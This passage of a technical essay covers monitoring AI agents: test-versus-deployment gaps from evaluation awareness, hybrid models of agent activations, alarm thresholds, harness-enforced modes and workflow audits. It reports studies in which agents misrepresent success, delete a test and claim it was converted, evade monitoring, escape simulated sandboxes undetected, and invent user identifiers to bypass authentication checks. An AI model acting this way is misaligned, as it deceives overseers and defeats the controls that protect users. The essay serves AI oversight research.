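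An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. An overseer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because even the direction of the error can vary.

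Developers don't always report this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer judged awareness of a test to have shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published safety report gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

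AISI faced the same problem in its tests for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. They also test whether models can distinguish evaluation from deployment. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI concluded that this was not enough to show how the models would behave in real use, because the models might have recognised the test and the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

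In a hybrid automaton, the model's belief that it is being tested could be a hidden variable that affects the guards. If almost every test run starts with a high value of this variable, the logs contain little information about jumps that occur at low values. Adding the variable to the state would show that this data is missing but wouldn't supply it. A probe for the variable would also need validation on data from real use.

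One remedy is to make tests more like deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations, with users' identities removed, and has the new model take over. For a tool-using agent, the simulation must also supply realistic results when the new model makes tool calls that differ from those in the original conversation.

Another remedy is to measure real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026, Transluce) analysed 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. If an agent misbehaved in 2 per cent of runs, the chance that 1,000 independent test runs would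 all be clean is about two in a billion. An overseer who found both such a clean test record and a 2 per cent rate in use should therefore conclude that the tests don't resemble the work, or that the two sets of labels measure different things.

### After a change of model, prompt or tools

A test result can also expire because someone changes the agent. Baheri and Wei's certificate survives a new language model, but only if the environment, interface, permissions, abstraction and definition of harm stay the same. A model of activations has much less protection:

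| Change | What may still hold | What to test or rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Jumps that the harness forbids | Probes, regimes, flows, guards and all sampled rates |
| New instructions in the prompt | Harness rules and possible tool results | Starting states, learned guards, probe thresholds and all sampled rates |
| New tool or permission | Harness rules that don't involve it | Permitted jumps, resets, possible results and the failure set |
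| New kind of task | Harness rules | Error bounds and all sampled rates |

AISI's sandbox tests show how quickly a sampled rate can become outdated. As 凤凰网科技 reports, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, fewer than 15 per cent of earlier models' attempts succeeded without an alarm. For the pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, the figure was 45 per cent. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all its test runs. If that refusal rate applied in the weakest sandbox, about 16 per cent of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. An error bound based on the earlier models' attempts would still have been far too low for Mythos 5.2.

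A changed prompt is easier to overlook because the network's weights stay the same. But new instructions can change the dynamics the modeller observes, because the small state vector omits most of the cache. For instance, an instruction to finish every task without asking for help may make the agent give a false report more often after a failed tool call. The modeller should rerun the calibration with the new prompt, including the failed tool calls, before reusing the old error bound.

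## Using the model to monitor an agent

A monitor runs the model alongside the agent and determines at each step whether the agent may continue. It can use any of the models above, but its value depends on how early it warns, how often it is wrong and what the overseer can still do after a warning.

### The monitoring loop

The monitor repeats four operations:

1. Estimate the current mode and continuous state from the log and the activations.
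2. Use the flows, guards and resets to work out which states are possible after the next step.
3. Compare the possible states with the backward tube, the states from which the agent can fail within a chosen time.
4. Let the agent continue, ask a human or stop the run.

In the earlier example with an invented risk score, a tool step changes the score $x$ to $0.9x + 0.15$, give or take 0.05, and a score above 0.8 is a failure. Suppose a probe measures the score with an error of at most 0.06. After the first planning step, the model allows scores from 0.05 to 0.25. The probe reads 0.22, so the score is between 0.16 and 0.28. The true score must be in both ranges, so it is between 0.16 and 0.25. One tool step turns this range into 0.244 to 0.425. The probe now reads 0.34, which narrows the range to between 0.28 and 0.40.

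An agent with a score above 0.354 can fail within three tool steps. The reading is below that limit but the top of the range is above it, so the monitor should now alert any overseer who needs three steps of warning. If the probe had read 0.55, no score would have fitted both the reading and the forecast. The model or the probe would then have to be wrong, and the monitor should report this as a separate kind of alarm. An unfamiliar tool result could cause such a mismatch.

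The harness log records whether the agent is planning or using a tool, but the monitor has to infer a hidden regime from past activations. A worst-case monitor keeps a separate range of states for every regime it cannot rule out and acts on the worst of them. A probabilistic monitor averages the risk across regimes, weighted by how likely each one is. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of being in a regime where 30 per cent of runs fail, and a 90 per cent chance of being in one where 1 per cent fail, the risk of failure is 3.9 per cent.

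Engineers already write limits for physical systems in this form. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) adds a failure mode to a thermostat's automaton. Every other mode has a transition to the failure mode for when the temperature falls below 15 degrees or rises above 25.

### How much warning a human needs

If an agent calls a tool every 20 seconds and a reviewer takes 30 minutes to respond, the agent makes 90 calls before the reviewer responds. In the risk-score example, 15 tool steps in a row are enough to guarantee failure. A tube covering 90 tool steps would contain every state, so the alarm would always be on.

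The practical solution is for the harness to hold each doubtful tool call until the reviewer answers, so that the forecast only has to reach the next call. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring of internal agents as offline, with reviews after a session has finished. With offline monitoring, a warning may arrive after someone has merged the agent's code.

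Some failures can be predicted early. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predicted from an agent's activations whether it would fail its task. For Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping benchmark WebShop, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the TextCraft benchmark, it was already 0.86 in the first round. How early a monitor can warn of failure therefore has to be measured for each model and kind of task. There may be less warning of misreports, because an agent can begin and finish one in a single message.

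### Setting the thresholds

A monitor that estimates the probability of failure $p$ can weigh it against the costs. Suppose a failure costs $L$ = 500 dollars, a human check costs $c$ = 5 dollars and abandoning a run costs $S$ = 50 dollars. A human with enough time prevents a fraction $e$ = 0.8 of failures.

| Decision | Expected cost | Cheapest when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $pL$ | Below 1.25% |
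| Ask a human | $c + (1 - e)pL$ | From 1.25% to 45% |
| Stop | $S$ | Above 45% |

If the warning comes too late for the human to act, asking achieves nothing ($e$ is zero), and the overseer should stop the run whenever $p$ is above 10 per cent. A worst-case tube cannot be used for this calculation, because it shows only whether failure is possible. It is useful for failures so serious that any possibility of them justifies a check.

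The overseer may also have a limit on the rate of false alarms, and needs enough safe runs to show that a threshold keeps false alarms within it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number, which follows from the same arithmetic as the earlier bound from runs without failures. If the threshold is the highest score among the safe runs, 95 per cent confidence requires 59 independent runs for a limit of 5 per cent and 299 for a limit of 1 per cent. In an earlier example, half of all alarms would be right only if the limit was one false alarm in 174 honest runs, which requires 520 runs. Each run's score must be its highest at any step, because false alarms accumulate over steps.

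A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Gao tested whether monitors could predict if an agent would obey a planted instruction it had just read in a tool result. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms, gave 18.7 and 20.0 per cent on the test cases. Results were better on two benchmarks of single requests, where monitors combining activations with text caught 64 and 72 per cent of positive cases at the 5 per cent setting.

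### When the agent reacts to the monitor

An agent may behave differently once a monitor starts blocking its actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes two systems that look identical in unmonitored runs. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. An overseer therefore cannot determine from unmonitored logs alone which system they have.

Ray also reran an agent on 949 tasks that contained attacks. A strict filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78 per cent of calls and reduced task success from 25 to 18 per cent. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this filter and 5 succeeded only with it. Chance differences between runs may partly explain those five, but a test on old logs would have missed them.

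Blocking can fail more badly than this. Dantas and colleagues describe a customer-service study in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

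Blocking an agent's calls can also help it. Baheri and Wei blocked forbidden calls and asked the model to choose again, ending the run at the fourth refusal in a row. A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because after a block it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. An overseer cannot predict which of these reactions an agent will have, and so must run the final test of any monitor with the monitor switched on.

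### What four kinds of monitor can claim

| Monitor | What it reads | What a warning means | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Messages and tool calls | The text resembles misconduct | Anything the text does not reveal |
| Probe | Activations | The activations resemble those in labelled bad cases | Kinds of failure absent from its training data |
| Markov chain over logs | Logged facts | The chance of reaching an unsafe state is too high | Anything nobody logged |
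| Hybrid model | Logs and activations | The agent can reach failure within a given number of steps | Jumps and dynamics that the model lacks |

The first two can assess the present without forecasting, although a modeller can train either to predict an outcome. A chain such as ProbGuard produces an explicit forecast, which is limited by the quality of its predicates. The hybrid model could provide the most detail, including how the risk depends on both the mode and the state, but it also requires the most assumptions.

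Probes have only slightly outperformed text monitors in direct comparisons. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the two had AUROCs within about 0.01 of each other when detecting sabotage by agents. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe scored 0.81 on reasoning problems, against 0.78 and 0.77 for a text baseline at two model sizes. Cost is a stronger argument for probes, since Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the text monitors as orders of magnitude more expensive to run.

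Gao proves a limit on what activations can add. A fixed model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about the outcome that the full input lacks. A monitor that made perfect use of that input could therefore do as well as any probe. Real monitors use it imperfectly, and they usually do not know what beliefs a model's weights encode. This is why a probe could tell lies from identically worded honest denials in the hidden-goal tests. The regimes and flows of a hybrid model also come from activations, so the same limit applies to them, and experiments are needed to show whether they help in practice.

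### The experiment that would settle it

The test is to remove one part of the hybrid model at a time and compare the resulting monitors on the same traces:

| Version | Modes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid model | Several | A separate flow for each mode, with guards and resets |
| Without modes | None | One smooth nonlinear flow with a similar number of parameters |
| Without continuous dynamics | Several | A Markov chain over the same modes |
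| Without either | None | A threshold on the current probe score |

The version without modes needs a nonlinear flow, because the full model could outperform a single linear flow even if the agent had no modes. The version without continuous dynamics may use activations to identify the current mode, but not to predict the next one. The comparison should also include a text monitor, because an overseer would otherwise use one.

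Each version's threshold should be set on separate data so that all versions flag the same share of honest runs, for instance 1 per cent. The main result would be the share of misreports that each version flags at least a given number of steps in advance. If 20 per cent of all misreports were caught only by the first of two versions and 10 per cent only by the second, the test would need about 230 misreports for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At one misreport per hundred runs, that would take about 23,000 runs, so researchers would have to use tasks designed to provoke false reports.

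Task difficulty could also distort the comparison, because a monitor that recognises hard tasks will predict failure well without detecting anything about the particular run. To address this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps all runs of a task together in either the training set or the test set, and measures whether a probe can rank runs of the same task. It also cuts each run after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to see how early the signal appears. The hybrid experiment should take the same steps.

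Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a tool-using agent. Carson and Reisizadeh removed similar parts from their model of written reasoning, but scored each version on predicting the next vector, not on catching failures. Wei and colleagues tested cluster and transition scores separately, but without continuous dynamics or tools.

If the version without modes did as well as the full model, an overseer could use it and would not have to interpret the modes. If the Markov chain did as well, the overseer might not need to model the activations' dynamics. I suspect the mode would help most around tool calls, where the harness log already records it.

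### Imposing modes through the harness

A designer can also impose modes instead of discovering them. Suppose a harness offers the delete tool only after a user has confirmed the deletion. The agent then has an unconfirmed mode and a confirmed one, and it cannot jump from the unconfirmed mode to a deletion, whatever the language model writes. This part of the abstraction is true by construction as long as the harness works and the agent has no other way to delete files.

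Designers can check such a graph before the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues report that the tool AgentProof checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 agent workflows it examined, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, extend the idea to rules with numbers. Their method, called proof-constrained actions, requires the agent to submit each action in a fixed format. Ordinary software translates the action into logical constraints, and a solver checks whether these are consistent with the current state and a list of safety rules. The harness runs the action only if they are consistent.

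One test by Wu and colleagues sets a daily transfer limit of 500. An agent could try to evade it by making three transfers of 200, each under the limit. The third would bring the total to 600, so the solver finds a contradiction and the harness blocks that transfer. A second rule stops the agent from raising the limit without a high enough privilege level. Wu and colleagues prove by induction that every reachable state obeys the rules, in the same way as the earlier invariant proof. Their system blocked every attack in this test, while a language-model judge's accuracy varied from 43 to 100 per cent depending on the agent. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision.

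The paper presents these tests as illustrations, and the proof depends on the translation being faithful and on the agent being unable to bypass the solver. The paper also acknowledges that the proof rules out only violations of the written rules, so a harmful action that no rule mentions will pass.

A false report can pass in this way: if a deletion fails and the agent writes that the file is gone, it breaks no rule about tools. A rule against false reports would be hard to enforce, because software can add up transfers but cannot reliably decide whether free text is true. Ray likewise distinguishes facts that software can check exactly from meanings that need a fallible judge. He also proves that a gate which acts before each action cannot guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, since it cannot undo the payment or make the agent confirm it. For the same reason, such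 a gate cannot guarantee that the agent eventually reports every failed deletion.

A harness can partly solve this by writing the facts itself. It could copy the deletion's status from the log into every final message. The user would then see the failure even if the agent left it out. But the agent could still explain the failure away, or claim to have tested something thoroughly when no single log entry shows whether it did.

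False information can also enter through the arguments of permitted calls. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems and found that none fully checked whether the identifiers and credentials an agent supplied were genuine. A harness could look up each identifier in a trusted list before running the call.

### Auditing a workflow before deployment

Before an organisation has an agent, it can estimate where one will need supervision. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, built a Markov decision process from a company's records of 251,734 purchases. Their rule sends a decision to a human if the current state has fewer than 50 past examples, if the amounts involved are too high, or if the next step is too unpredictable. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is 1 bit for a choice between two equally common next steps and 2 bits for a choice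 among four.

With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2 per cent of steps could go ahead without a human, but only 49.6 per cent of purchases could do so from start to finish. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3 and 7.1 per cent. A budget based on single steps would therefore badly underestimate how many purchases need a human.

The same data give the cost of oversight. If an automatic decision costs $c_A$ and a human one costs $c_H$, the expected cost of a case is

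$$c_A\,\mathbb{E}[T] + (c_H - c_A)\sum_s D(s)\,G(s),$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions, $D(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, and $G(s)$ is 1 if that state goes to a human and 0 otherwise.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested the rule on later purchases with a simulated agent that always took the most common next step. With the stricter limit, there were 3.02 human decisions per purchase, and 55.6 per cent of purchases had no automatic error. With the looser limit, the figures were 2.26 and 49.6 per cent. If each human decision costs 5 dollars more than an automatic one, the stricter limit costs 3.80 dollars more per purchase than the looser one, which is worth paying if an error costs more than about 63 dollars.

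These figures describe a company's employees and software, and an automatic step counted as correct only if it matched what they had done. A language model could make different mistakes in states that look routine. The audit is most useful for deciding where the harness should initially require approval.

### Controls that weaken over time

Carlucci and colleagues study the organisation around the agent as well as the agent itself. They define loss of control as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Using public documents, they applied three hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One hazard they identify is that a command to stop the agent can arrive too late, even if no single component fails, because a signal sat in a queue or the organisation took too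 long to decide.

Safeguards can also weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and review more code in the same time. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin for error. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code and then check the code against that explanation instead of judging it independently. The researchers had no operational data, so they present these patterns as possibilities to investigate. Anyone building a hybrid model therefore has a reason to record the harness's permissions and the reviewers' response times along with the agent's state.

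### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who has to approve a monitor can ask for six things:

| Item | What the modeller should supply | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| State definition | The variables, time step and failure set, with a search for histories that share a state but end differently | A list of activation dimensions |
| Mode evidence | Whether the harness imposes each mode, people label it or an algorithm finds it, and a comparison with a smooth model | A criterion that favours several regimes |
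| Held-out fit | Forecasts over the full warning time on new tasks, using only past data | A high one-step $R^2$ |
| Soundness argument | For each missing jump, the harness rule that prevents it or an upper bound on its probability | The jump's absence from the logs |
| Alarm rates | False alarms per run, failures caught and warning time, at a threshold fixed in advance and with the monitor switched on | An AUROC |
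| Refitting rule | The changes that trigger a new test, who runs it and what protects users meanwhile | A promise to retrain regularly |

A new language model should always trigger the refitting rule. Until the new tests are complete, the overseer can keep the harness's restrictions and require human approval for any action that is hard to reverse.

The first test is to run the new agent on 100 safe tasks with the old threshold. If the false-alarm limit is 5 per cent, ten or more alarms are a good reason to refit, because a true rate of 5 per cent would produce that many only about 3 per cent of the time. Fewer alarms would not show that the monitor still works, since it might have stopped responding to anything. The second test should therefore replay staged failures, such as deletions that return an error, and check that the monitor still flags any false reports that follow. If the new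 agent reports every failure honestly, this test cannot show whether the monitor would flag a false report, and the old detection rate should not be carried over.
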